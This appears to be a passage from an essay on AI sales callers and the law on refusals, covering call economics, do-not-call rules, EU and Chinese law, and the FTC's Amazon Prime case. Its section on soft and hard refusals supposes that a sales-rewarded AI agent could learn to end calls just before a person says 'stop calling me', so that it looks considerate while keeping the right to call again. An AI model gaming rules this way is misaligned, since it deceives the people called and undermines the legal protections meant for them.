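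The agent responds to refusals, but only as one sign among many that a sale is unlikely. It also cuts off many people who have refused nothing. According to Manzoor and colleagues, the aggressive version quit 1,595 of the 2,438 calls at 30 seconds, while the salespeople had quit none by then. Some of those customers may only have been asking who was calling.

### When a minute costs two cents

Suppose a customer has just said that she isn't interested. A sale is worth €100, and there is a 0.5% chance that she agrees in the next minute and no chance after that, so the minute is worth €0.50 in expected sales. Under the stopping rule, a human caller who costs €0.60 a minute should end the call, but an AI caller that costs €0.02 a minute should continue, for an expected profit of €0.48, even though her refusal is just as clear.

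The human caller breaks even at a 0.6% chance of a sale and the AI caller at 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Very few refusals are firm enough for a company to be confident that the odds are lower than that.

These invented prices can also be applied to the study's results:

| | Value of the sales lost | Saved with a human caller | Saved with an AI caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can quit at 60 or 90 seconds | €400 | €1,656 | €55 |
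| Agent can also quit at 30 seconds | €2,200 | €2,484 | €83 |

Quitting early pays for itself when the caller is human, even if the firm doesn't use the spare hours to call anyone else, but it loses money either way when the caller is an AI. A company that trained a stopping agent for its AI callers would therefore set the thresholds much higher, and the agent would rarely quit.

Even calls that look hopeless could be worth continuing if an AI makes them. After 60 seconds, GPT-4.1 could pick out the least promising 60% of the test calls, about 1,460, on which salespeople had spent 55 hours. All of them failed, but that is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%, using the usual 95% bound. At €100 a sale, that rate would be worth €0.20 a call, enough to pay for ten minutes of the AI's time.

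The larger saving is in opportunity cost. A salesperson who stays with one customer can't ring another, which is why the study values a minute at 1.7% of a sale. A company can run many copies of an AI caller at once, so a long call need not delay the next one. The AI also doesn't get tired or want to go home. In the study, calls near the end of a shift were 94 seconds shorter on average, and salespeople shortened promising calls too.

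Fraudsters have long faced the same calculation. Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that an obviously dubious email saves a scammer effort because only the most gullible people reply. Schneier and Raghavan predicted in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023) that language models would remove the limit on scammers' effort by taking over the slow work of persuasion. Most sales calls are not fraud, but the cost of human labour has protected unlikely buyers much as it has protected unlikely victims.

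A defender of AI callers could reply that when calls are cheap, respecting a refusal is cheap too. In the example, ending the call after the refusal costs the company only €0.48. That is a good argument for a rule that makes the agent stop, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to stop without one, since an agent rewarded for profit will choose €0.48 over nothing.

### What limits an AI caller instead

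A company with AI callers may run out of people to ring long before it runs out of calling time. This could make the company more careful, since annoying a customer today may lose a sale next year. But it could also make the company more persistent. The stopping agent ends calls early because there is always someone else to ring, and once the company has rung everyone on its list, it has more reason to keep trying the people who said no.

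An experiment with charity emails suggests that the risk of losing subscribers can be a weak deterrent to sending reminders. In *The hidden costs of nudging*, Damgaard and Gravert (2016) describe how a Danish charity emailed about 17,000 recent donors and sent some of them a reminder a week later. The reminder increased donations, but also the number of people who left the mailing list. Using a second experiment with 43,000 donors, Damgaard and Gravert estimated that each reminder costs a person who doesn't give about $2.35, mostly in annoyance and guilt. The charity still gains $0.18 per reminder after allowing for the future donations it loses. The $2.35 is rough because it depends on a model of why people unsubscribe, but the true cost would have to be below $0.18 for the charity's gain to exceed the harm to a non-giver.

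Fines could change the calculation if they were large and likely enough. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, has collected nearly $400 million since 2003 from callers it accused of making billions of unwanted calls, according to its *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025). Even if "billions" means only two billion, that is 20 cents a call. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says that illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines and often get around new countermeasures by switching numbers. An established telecoms firm differs because regulators can find it and it has assets to lose.

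Reputation also restrains established firms more than obscure ones. The firm in the stopping study was calling its own mobile customers, and it told the researchers that spending less time on unlikely buyers might improve customer satisfaction. A company could add customer satisfaction to the agent's reward. But Manzoor and colleagues point out that rewarding long-run customer value could encourage an agent to persist longer, since a customer who stays for years is worth more than a single sale.

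People can also protect themselves by having software answer the phone. *FEND* (2026), which describes how AI callers can work out who or what has picked up, found that an AI assistant answered for the person in 6.9% of 1,000 calls. Such assistants make it harder for a caller to wear someone down. But *FEND* treats mistaking one for voicemail as the most serious error, because the caller hangs up when it might still have reached the person. It recommends that the calling agent introduce itself and hold a short conversation.

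Complaints are the most direct limit, but they mainly protect people who complain. If a company subtracts the expected cost of complaints from its agent's reward, the agent has reason to leave irritable people alone and keep trying polite ones. In the example, if a complaint costs the company €50, another minute is unprofitable when the chance of a complaint is above about 1%. Another minute is still worthwhile with a customer who says "I'll think about it" and would never complain.

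## Automated sales calls and the law on "do not contact me"

The two cents a minute assumed above for an AI caller is close to a real price. *"It Doesn't Get Tired or Embarrassed"* (Xu, Zhao and Jin, 2026) describes how reporters from the Zhejiang Daily group in eastern China posed as property firms, car dealers and small lenders and approached more than ten suppliers of AI sales calls. The suppliers quoted 0.12 to 0.16 yuan a minute, about two US cents. Phone packages for human telesales staff cost about the same, so the saving is in wages.

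One supplier's manager said a robot can run three lines at once and place 3,000 calls a day, compared with 200 to 300 for a person. Hualong's *AI Sales Calls Surge This Summer* (2026), which carries a China National Radio report, gives a figure of 800 to 1,500 calls a day per robot, which would be consistent with the manager's claim if it refers to a single line. A robot that runs on a language model rents for 4,900 yuan a year, about $700. At 3,000 calls every day, that is less than 0.005 yuan per call.

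The radio reporters also logged in to a trial account. The software records which sentence caught a customer's interest and sends that information to the sales staff who follow up. A developer could use these records to train an agent on how people respond, although the report doesn't mention anyone doing so.

A man in the city of Taizhou received 26 automated sales calls between 1 and 13 October, including six in one day. He blocked a caller that was recruiting agents for a distillery, and it called from another number the next day. Another resident said the calls continued whether he hung up, clearly refused or blocked the number. In the reporters' informal survey of just over a hundred people, everyone had recently received AI sales calls. Three in ten had often heard from the same seller, which switched numbers when they blocked it. One respondent remembered that human callers could hear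 when he was hesitant or annoyed, and sometimes eased off.

One supplier told the reporters that it regularly replaces the numbers its robots call from, so blocking a number stops the calls only until the supplier switches to a new one. Another offered a database that listed more than 500,000 Taizhou residents and their jobs, and said it had gathered the data from public web pages.

A property sales manager, Ms Sun, said her firm had set the same kind of software not to redial anyone who clearly refused, because it knew customers were tired of frequent calls. Her firm still uses AI for the first round of calls. The firm using the software therefore chooses whether a refusal is final, and the person who refuses can't see which setting it chose.

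The problem extends beyond China to Australia. In December 2026, Australia's financial regulator released recordings of AI bots cold-calling people about their retirement savings. It warned that AI lets the companies that find sales leads reach far more people (Recamara, 2026, *AI bots now cold-calling Australians about their super, ASIC warns*).

### Two American lawsuits

Joseph Scolaro sued the life insurance company Insurance Supermarket in Florida on 30 October 2026. *Class action alleges Insurance Supermarket kept calling after stop requests* (Richards, 2026) describes his allegations, which no court has yet tested. The calls allegedly began around June with an AI-generated voice, which passed him to a call centre worker and then to an insurance agent. The recordings never named the company, and he sometimes waited 20 minutes or more before someone told him its name. He says he asked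 the agents dozens of times to stop calling.

In July, Scolaro put his number on the National Do Not Call Registry, a government list of people who don't want sales calls. On 12 August he wrote to the company and demanded that it stop calling. A representative apologised the next day and said his number was now on the company's internal do-not-call list. By Scolaro's account, the calls continued until at least 19 September, more than three weeks after the legal deadline for stopping.

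If this is right, people heard his refusals, and one of them confirmed in writing that the company had recorded his request, so the problem was not that a machine misunderstood him. Either the company's own dialling system didn't use its do-not-call list, or someone else was calling on its behalf without the list. He anticipates the second possibility in his complaint and argues that the company is responsible for outside callers because it authorised them and accepted the calls they transferred.

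In the other suit, a Massachusetts man says that Cambridge Honda, a car dealer, keeps calling him with recordings that ask whether he wants to sell his car (Kalmowitz, 2026, *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls*). He is also seeking to sue on behalf of others. His case need not depend on whether he ever told the dealer to stop, because US law generally requires a company to get permission before it makes a sales call with an artificial voice.

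### What the main rules require

Laws differ in what they count as a refusal, whom it binds, how long it lasts and how they penalise a breach. The table covers the main rules in the US, the EU and China.

| Rule | What counts as a no | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Telemarketing Sales Rule: company lists | Telling a caller that you don't want its calls | The seller and anyone calling for it | No end date | $53,088 a call |
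| US Telephone Consumer Protection Act: company lists | Asking a company not to call | The seller, and affiliates the person would expect | Five years | $500 a call in a private suit, $1,500 if wilful |
| US National Do Not Call Registry | Registering a number | Most companies that sell by phone | Until the person removes the number or gives it up | Either of the above |
| US consent rule for artificial voices | Never having agreed, or withdrawing consent | The caller | Until the person agrees | $500 a call, $1,500 if wilful |
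| US CAN-SPAM Act, on commercial email | Opting out by the method in the email | The company or division that sent it | Until the person opts back in | $53,088 an email |
| US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | Refusing in writing to pay, or asking in writing for contact to stop | The debt collector | No end date | Actual losses plus $1,000 |
| US debt-collection call limit | Nothing: the limit applies anyway | The debt collector, separately for each debt | Seven days at a time | Actual losses plus $1,000 |
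| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 21 | Objecting to direct marketing | The company that controls the data | No end date | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU ban on persistent unwanted solicitation | The law doesn't define it | Any business dealing with consumers | The law doesn't define it | Varies by country |
| China's consumer protection regulations, Article 24 | Never having agreed, or cancelling | Any business | Until the person agrees | 30,000 yuan under telecoms licensing rules |

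The national registry and the company lists overlap on purpose. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, helped to create the registry, its order in the Federal Register (2003) kept the company lists for people who only want particular companies to stop calling. The registry also exempts companies' calls to existing customers and to people who have made an enquiry. If the man who filled in the gym's web form had registered his number, an employee could still ring him for three months after his enquiry, unless he told the gym to stop. The gym would also need his written consent to call him with an AI voice.

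### Refusing the offer and refusing the next call

Under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, a company must stop calling a person once they say they don't want its calls. Someone who turns down a membership by saying "No, it's too expensive" hasn't clearly said that. The rule therefore makes roughly the distinction that Caponetto's account of refusal suggests, and a company that hears only a plain no to an offer may call with another one the next week.

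The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is more generous to the person refusing. If they write "I refuse to pay", without mentioning calls or letters, the collector must stop contacting them, except to confirm that it is stopping or to tell them about legal steps it may take. The same rule would restrict a seller more, because a seller usually has no way to get a customer's money except by asking, while a collector is still owed the debt and can sue for it. The refusal must be in writing, and the Act generally doesn't bind a lender that collects its own debts.

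When someone asks a company to stop calling, the FTC's rule also forbids the company to hang up on them, make them listen to a sales pitch before accepting the request, or tell them to call a different number. For sales calls with recorded or artificial voices, the FTC and the FCC both require an automatic opt-out, by voice or key press. The opt-out must add the number to the company's do-not-call list and end the call at once, which rules out the light retention attempt that ByteDance's test allowed.

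But this makes the difference between a soft and a hard refusal very valuable to the caller. The company can ring again after "I'll think about it" but not after "stop calling me". An agent rewarded for sales over several calls could learn to end the call just before an irritated person says "stop calling me". The agent would sound considerate on a recording, and the company would still be allowed to ring again.

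### Withdrawing consent from an artificial voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires prior consent for most calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, so silence counts as a refusal. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are artificial, so a company generally needs a person's written consent before using one in a sales call. In 2025, however, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A company could now argue in court that an AI voice is not artificial, though that argument looks hard to win.

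People can also withdraw consent. Until recently, they could do so in any reasonable way, and the company had to work out what they meant. The FCC changed this in an order of 1 October 2026. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives 25 November as the date on which the new rules were due to take effect. A company may now choose one or more of these as the only ways to withdraw consent:

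- a spoken or key-press opt-out during the call
- a reply to a text with one of seven standard terms, such as "stop", "quit" or "unsubscribe"
- a website or phone number for opt-outs

The company must clearly tell people which method it has chosen. It can then ignore attempts to withdraw consent in any other way.

The FCC's draft *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), published in September, gives the reasons. Banks said that systems that recognise refusals in any wording were expensive to build. An energy industry group complained that some people deliberately used ambiguous phrases so they could sue when a company missed them. Consumer advocates also supported fixed methods, provided they were easy and automatic.

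A fixed method has an advantage, because a company can't claim to have misunderstood a key press. But the argument from cost is weaker for an AI agent, because an agent that can discuss someone's electricity bill can surely understand "please don't ring me again". Suppose a bank's AI rings about a late payment and has named a key press as the only way to opt out. The customer asks it in plain English to stop, and it replies fluently. The consent rule alone would still allow the bank to keep calling.

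Sales calls leave less room to work around a refusal. The FCC draft keeps the existing opt-out requirements for these calls, and a spoken request not to be called still counts under the rules on company do-not-call lists.

The order also sets the scope of a refusal when the person doesn't specify it. If someone opts out of a sales call, the company may make no more sales calls of this kind. If they opt out of an informational call, the company may treat the refusal as covering only that category of call. Under an earlier plan, which the FCC had delayed until 31 January 2027, a customer who stopped payment reminders from a bank would also have stopped its fraud alerts. No commenter opposed changing the plan, but some wanted companies to offer a single step that stops everything. The FCC has asked for more comments on that idea.

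Companies have up to ten business days to act on a request not to be contacted. The FCC is considering a shorter limit, and bankers, debt collectors and consumer advocates have jointly proposed seven business days, with exceptions. Either limit is long for an automated system that places 3,000 calls a day and could check an updated list before each one.

### Rules that only limit how often

Some rules limit the number of automated calls but leave it to the person to refuse them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *47 CFR 64.1200* (2025) allows tax-exempt nonprofits to call a home line with a recorded or artificial voice, without prior consent, up to three times in any 30 days. Healthcare providers can make one such call a day, up to three a week. Both must stop when the person opts out.

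A limit of three calls in 30 days allows 36 calls a year. If each call has an independent 3% chance of getting a donation, as in the gym example, a charity that makes all 36 has about a 67% chance of getting at least one donation from a person who never opts out. The limit prevents six calls in a day, but it does little for someone who keeps saying "not today" and is too polite to opt out.

Debt collectors face a similar limit. Under federal rules in effect since 2021, a collector is presumed to be harassing someone if it calls more than seven times in seven days about a debt, or calls again within seven days of a conversation about it. Either side can challenge the presumption with evidence about the particular calls. The count is usually separate for each debt, so a collector could try to call a person with three debts 21 times in a week before the presumption applies.

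The EU also bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote means, except where national law justifies them to enforce a contract. A single call after a refusal may well not count as persistent. The same list of banned practices is stricter about door-to-door salespeople, who may not ignore even one request to leave or not to return.

### A no without conditions

Article 21 of the GDPR comes closest to making a refusal final. A person can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason, and the company must then stop using their personal data for that purpose. The company can't argue that its own interests are strong enough to override the person's, as it can with most other objections.

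The right covers data as well as calls. It extends to profiling connected with direct marketing, so the gym could not keep working out the best time to ring a man who had objected. It might also prevent the gym from using a recording of his refusal to train its sales agent, though the gym could argue that this training helps it sell to other people and isn't marketing to him. The text of Article 21 doesn't settle this question, and US do-not-call rules barely address it because they are about contacting him.

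Another EU law requires consent before a company uses automated calling systems for direct marketing, so Article 21 matters most for AI callers when someone has agreed to calls and later regrets it, or when a company uses their data in some other way. It is less clear whether "I'm not interested" would count as an objection, because a company could say the person had only rejected one offer.

China's rules are at least as strict on paper. Article 24 of the regulations on consumer protection forbids commercial calls and messages without consent. Businesses must give people who have consented a clear and convenient way to cancel, and must stop immediately when they do, with no ten-day allowance. The civil code separately protects people's private peace from unwanted calls. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor quoted by Hualong, wants every AI calling system to have a built-in list of people who have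 refused and limits on how often it can call.

Requiring consent in advance avoids some of the trouble with soft refusals, because a person who has never agreed doesn't need to find the right words to refuse. Once they have agreed, however, none of these laws clearly treats "I'll think about it" as withdrawing consent.

### Ways around a no

A company that switches numbers after a refusal can get past a block on the person's phone. But the legal duty belongs to the company, so a call from the new number breaks the same rule as a call from the old one. To enforce the rule, the person first has to find out who is calling. If Scolaro's account is right, that could take 20 minutes on each call.

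A corporate group can sometimes keep calling under another name after a person asks it to stop. In the US, a request to stop sales calls covers an affiliate only if the person would reasonably expect it to, given the caller's name and the product. A man who tells a gym to stop may still hear from a vitamin company with the same owner. The joint proposal from bankers, debt collectors and consumer advocates would go further and treat a division as a separate caller if it gets its own consent and always presents itself under its own name. This would let a bank's mortgage division keep calling a customer who has refused calls about credit cards, but it would also give large groups a reason to operate under many names.

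Consent given to one company doesn't automatically cover its affiliates either. Lexus of Manhattan agreed to pay $695,000 to settle claims that it texted customers of an affiliated Honda dealership without permission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Manhattan Lexus Dealer to Pay $695,000 to Settle Junk Fax Suit* (2025). The 418 customers would get $250 each, together about 15% of the total, and the rest would go to lawyers' fees and other costs.

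Contractors make it harder to establish who is responsible for a sales call. In June 2026, a US appeals court ruled that the insurer Allstate was not liable for sales calls by a subcontractor separated from it by a chain of other contractors (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court rules Allstate not liable for subcontractor's telemarketing calls*). In November, people filed two new suits against Allstate and companies calling for it, over artificial or prerecorded voices in calls selling Allstate insurance (Levine, 2026, *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*). A contractor's AI agent may never receive the insurer's list of people who have refused calls, and the insurer then has a legal reason not to check the contractor's calls too closely.

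A refusal on one channel may also leave the others open. The CAN-SPAM Act lets companies send a first email without consent, so someone who tells a company to stop calling can still get its emails until they opt out of those too. A debt collector must stop phoning a person who asks it to, but it may send letters instead. Courts disagree about whether the do-not-call rules cover text messages. A federal court rejected an Illinois car dealership's arguments that the rules protect neither texts nor mobile phones, as Orrick's *Court allows putative class action to proceed* (2026) describes. Another federal court in Illinois had ruled the other way on texts in 2025.

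The wording of a refusal also matters in email. The CAN-SPAM Act lets the sender choose how recipients opt out, usually through a link. If a customer only replies that they are happy with their current supplier, an email agent can probably send another pitch without breaking the law.

The Telemarketing Sales Rule exempts most calls to businesses, so most calls like Fliggy's to hotel managers would be exempt in the US. The national Do Not Call Registry doesn't cover political calls, though campaigns generally need consent before calling mobile phones with an artificial voice. In October 2026, the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

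### What breaking the rules costs in practice

In the earlier example, an AI caller made €0.48 by staying on the line for a minute after a refusal. An unlawful call that earned about the same would not be worth making if the chance of paying $500 for it was above roughly one in a thousand. Private lawsuits can therefore deter even very cheap calls, if people can identify the company and it has money.

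The satellite television company Dish Network fits that description. In 2017, a jury held it responsible for more than 51,000 calls that one of its dealers made to people on the national registry, and the judge tripled the damages to about $61 million. Dish later agreed to pay $210 million to settle a separate case with the federal government and four states. The case over the dealer's calls shows that using an outside caller doesn't always protect a company, regardless of the outcome in Allstate's case.

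Callers who hide are much harder to punish. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall penalties since 2015 and collected $6,790. The national registry is also weak against companies willing to break the law, because they can choose not to check it. It holds more than 258 million numbers, and nearly 10,000 sellers, telemarketers and exempt organisations subscribed to it in the 2025 financial year, according to the FTC.

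In 2020, Italy's data protection authority fined the telecoms company TIM €27.8 million, partly for marketing calls to people who had refused them or never agreed. Callers working for TIM rang one person 155 times in a month.

China's penalties are tiny in comparison. The telecoms licensing rules that Xu and colleagues cite allow fines of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. Even if a company paid the maximum every year for a robot that placed 3,000 calls a day, the fine would add less than 0.03 yuan to each call, the price of about eleven seconds of call time.

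Most complaints don't get that far. The suppliers disguise the numbers that people see and route the calls through other lines, so when someone complains to the phone company that owns the number, it finds no record of the call. One supplier's salesman assured the reporters that people would complain but the complaints would never reach the client. Wu Di, a telecoms researcher at Tongji University, proposes that investigators be able to trace a complaint from the number to the seller, the robot's supplier and the source of the customer's data. They could then also look for sellers that change numbers to get past a refusal.

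## Amazon Prime and the FTC's rules on offers to people who are cancelling

In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon over how it signed people up for Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video, and how it treated people who wanted to leave. A subscription company keeps collecting money until the customer manages to cancel, so even a delay that changes nobody's mind can bring in another month's fee. Amazon used web pages rather than an AI agent, but anyone who builds a cancellation chatbot also has to decide how often to try to keep a customer who has asked to leave.

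### After "End Membership"

Amazon launched its cancellation process in 2016 and called it "Iliad" internally. The FTC describes it page by page in its *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023). On a computer, a customer opened a menu and chose "Prime Membership", the eleventh option in the third column. On the next page she clicked "Manage Membership" and then "End Membership". The last click was a hard refusal, but it only took her to the start of Iliad. If she instead asked customer service to cancel, staff had to encourage her to use Iliad and could send her a link to it.

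The first page of Iliad had an invitation to look back at her "journey with Prime" and a list of the services she had used, with links to start shopping, watching or listening. Clicking any of these links took her out of the cancellation process, and she remained a member. Two of the three buttons at the bottom, "Remind Me Later" and "Keep My Benefits", did the same, and only the middle button continued the cancellation.

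On the second page, Amazon suggested that she switch between monthly and annual payment, and offered discounts to students and people on government assistance. Next to a warning icon, it told her that cancelling would affect "items tied to your Prime membership". The same three choices were at the bottom.

On the third page she could ask for a reminder, keep her membership, pause it, end it on the next billing date, or end it now with a partial refund. Both of the last two options stopped future charges, which was what she wanted, though the FTC stresses that only the last cancelled immediately.

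Cancelling Amazon Prime took at least six clicks on a computer and eight on a phone, while joining took one or two. By the end of the cancellation process, a customer had seen "Remind Me Later" four times and the option to stay three times.

Some of this could have helped her. Paying annually saved about $41 a year at the prices in the complaint ($14.99 a month or $139 a year), which someone leaving because of the cost might want to know. "Remind Me Later" is harder to defend, because it was no more useful the fourth time than the first. Repeating a request that someone has declined is called *nagging*. It is a *dark pattern*, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make.

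Some customers left the process too early because they thought they had finished. Until October 2022, the US button leading from the first page to the second was labelled "Cancel My Benefits" or something similar, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025). Amazon had started changing it to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns. If McGowan is right that refusing is separate from communicating a refusal, a customer who clicked "Cancel My Benefits" and closed the page had refused, and the fault was in Amazon's website.

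### What Amazon measured

The FTC alleges that Amazon judged Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, by the number of cancellations it prevented. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites leaked documents showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. That figure combines people who took a better deal with people who gave up or got lost.

The FTC had evidence that many people who started Iliad, Amazon's process for cancelling Prime, but didn't finish it had not been persuaded to stay. Many of them used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. Other evidence suggested that people who failed to cancel had gone to another page without clicking a button to keep their membership. If an offer had changed their minds, more of them would probably have clicked that button or used their benefits. Amazon's own studies indicated that customers could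 find, understand and complete the process, and that other subscription services used similar ones.

Amazon also tested different ways for shoppers to decline Prime. During checkout, it showed them a large button that enrolled them in Prime and a small link to decline. One version of the link read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping", so to decline, shoppers had to say they didn't want something most people want. In September 2020, Amazon replaced the link with a "No thanks" button and made the price easier to see. Subscriptions fell, and according to the FTC, two executives decided that December to return permanently to the old design.

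Amazon's design process resembled training an agent on refusals, but slowly and by hand. Amazon tried different designs and kept those that produced more members, so a clear way to say no counted against a design. The FTC says the members lost to clearer designs were largely people who had never meant to join, while several Amazon employees testified that few customers enrolled by accident.

Amazon judged the Prime team by subscriber numbers. It judged a separate design team, which wanted clearer sign-up pages, partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. When the two teams met in 2018 to discuss the pages, each argued for the outcome that Amazon measured it on.

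A 2021 Prime memo contained the question, "How easy should we make it to cancel Prime?" The options included letting everyone cancel with a single click, or giving some customers a short route and others a longer one designed to persuade them to stay. According to the FTC, Amazon's executives made no changes then. Under pressure from regulators, Amazon began work on a shorter process for the EU later that year, and it cut the US version to two pages in March 2023.

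### What the judge decided

The main law in the case was the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It covers online sales with a *negative option*, meaning that the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. The seller must

- clearly disclose the important terms before it obtains the customer's billing information
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them
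- provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges.

Amazon argued that Prime had no negative option, because people join by clicking a button. Judge John Chun disagreed on 17 September 2025. He reasoned that each renewal works like a separate contract, which the customer accepts by saying nothing. On this view, a Prime member agrees again every month without doing anything, so it matters a great deal how easily she can cancel.

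The judge also ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure rule by collecting billing information before it showed customers the terms of Prime. He left the other main disputes to a jury, including whether cancelling was simple. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed", but found that a reasonable jury could decide either way. The FTC could point out that customers who chose "End Membership" had to confirm their decision three times before their membership ended. Amazon could point to its studies and to four other ways to cancel, including phone and online chat, though the FTC had evidence that customers rarely used them.

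Amazon also argued that the FTC was reading ROSCA to forbid truthful commercial speech. The judge denied Amazon's motion, but companies will make the same argument whenever a regulator tries to limit retention offers, because an offer of a cheaper plan is speech and is often true.

The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). No jury decided whether Iliad was simple, so another company with three pages of offers can still argue that its process is legal.

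### $2.5 billion and no limit on offers

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people, so the fund averages about $43 per person. The $2.5 billion total equals about five weeks of Prime subscription fees, which are $25 billion a year according to the FTC's complaint.

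Under the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), people who joined Prime through the disputed pages and hardly used it get up to $51 automatically. Others can claim up to $51 if they joined by accident or tried to cancel and failed, provided they used few benefits. At least $1 billion of the fund must reach customers, and any money left over goes back to Amazon.

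For ten years, the order requires Amazon to let customers cancel through the same medium they used to join. The process must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming". When Amazon offers Prime, it must include a clear way to decline, and the order gives "no thanks, I don't want free shipping" as an example of wording Amazon cannot use.

The order defines a "Save Offer" as any attempt to keep a customer who is trying to cancel, including giving her a reason to stay, but uses the term only to determine who gets a refund. People who took such an offer "inadvertently" count as having tried to cancel and failed. This is sensible, since clicking on an offer doesn't prove that someone changed her mind. The order doesn't limit how many offers Amazon may make. A cancellation process with one page of offers would probably comply, and Amazon could defend a process with two.

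Amazon neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, except where the order specifically states otherwise. It told reporters that it had "always followed the law" and worked hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Settles FTC Suit Alleging Prime Membership Trickery for $2.5 Billion*. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that Amazon also said the order largely matched the process it had used for several years. For US cancellations, that claim is hard to reconcile with the court's record, which dates the two-page version of the process to March 2023.

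### Asking before making an offer

The FTC had already considered a direct limit on retention attempts. *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, a September 2022 FTC staff report on manipulative design, described apps that keep asking for something without letting the user permanently decline, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The report had no legal force, but the FTC proposed a rule on subscriptions six months later.

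Under the 2023 proposal, a company would have had to cancel a subscription immediately when the customer asked, unless she clearly agreed to hear offers first. Her agreement would have covered only that attempt to cancel. The company could have asked one question, such as "Would you like to hear about other options before you go?", and would have had to cancel immediately if she said no.

The proposal would have come close to making a refusal final. Caponetto's analysis separates refusing an offer from refusing to be asked again. The proposal would have treated a request to cancel as both until customers said otherwise, so they would not have needed any special words to stop the offers.

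Businesses objected that many customers want a retention offer, and that some threaten to cancel to get a discount. They also argued that people need to know what they will lose by cancelling. The trade group for cable companies gave the example of a customer who cancels one service in a discounted bundle and then pays more for the rest. Some businesses also said that the proposal would violate their freedom of speech.

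The argument about discounts is weak, because a customer who wants one can say yes when asked whether she wants to hear offers. The argument about consequences is better, because the proposal defined a retention attempt so broadly that it could have included a plain warning that a customer was about to lose her stored photos. She might decline to hear "offers" without realising that she was also declining that warning. A narrower definition could have solved this by allowing one factual warning and no sales pitch.

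When the FTC adopted its final "click to cancel" rule in October 2024, it dropped the limit on retention offers. It accepted that the limit, as drafted, could keep useful information from customers, and left open the possibility of returning to the subject. The final rule required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. Companies could still make retention offers, provided these didn't become an unreasonable barrier.

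The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, about a week before its main requirements were due to take effect. It did so on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the rule was a good one. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives if a proposed rule would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. It skipped the analysis because it estimated that this rule would fall below that threshold, but an administrative law judge later found that the costs would be higher. By the FTC's own count, the rule covered about 106,000 businesses, so an average cost of about $943 each would have reached the threshold. The court held that the FTC had deprived businesses of a chance to comment on the analysis.

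The FTC restarted its rulemaking on 11 March 2026. It published no draft rule and asked whether a new one is needed, as Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) explains. The public had until 13 April to comment, after which the FTC could propose specific changes or do nothing, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026). Meanwhile, the FTC's 1973 rule is back in force, but it covers only plans that send people goods unless they refuse them in time.

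The FTC's present leadership sees more merit in automatic renewal than its predecessors did. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes the FTC's consumer protection director on how subscriptions can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service. Reviving the 2024 rule would not bring back the question about offers, because the FTC had removed that question before the court got involved. Any new FTC rule on subscriptions would replace the parts of the Amazon order that deal with joining and cancelling, so it could also loosen Amazon's obligations.

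### California's compromise

California allows retention offers, but under amendments that took effect in July 2025, a company that makes one online must show a prominent "click to cancel" button beside it. Before making an offer by phone, the company must tell the customer that she can complete the cancellation at any time by saying she wants to cancel. Once she says so, the company must process the cancellation promptly.

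| Rule | Can a company make offers to someone who is cancelling? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCA | Yes, if cancelling stays simple | In force |
| FTC proposal of 2023 | Only if the customer agrees to hear them | Dropped in 2024 |
| FTC "click to cancel" rule of 2024 | Yes, if leaving stays as easy as joining | Struck down in 2025 |
| Amazon order | Yes, if cancelling is not difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming | Binds Amazon until September 2035, unless a new FTC rule replaces it |
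| California, online | Yes, beside a button that cancels | In force |
| California, by phone | Yes, after explaining that she can cancel at any time by saying so | In force |

California's approach answers the businesses' best argument, because the customer sees the warning about her photos whether or not she would have agreed to hear it. But she also has to hear the start of a pitch she may not want, and on the phone she has to refuse twice. Saying "cancel" a second time is harder when a friendly voice has just offered her three free months than it is on a web page.

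### Suits against Uber, a gym chain and Air AI

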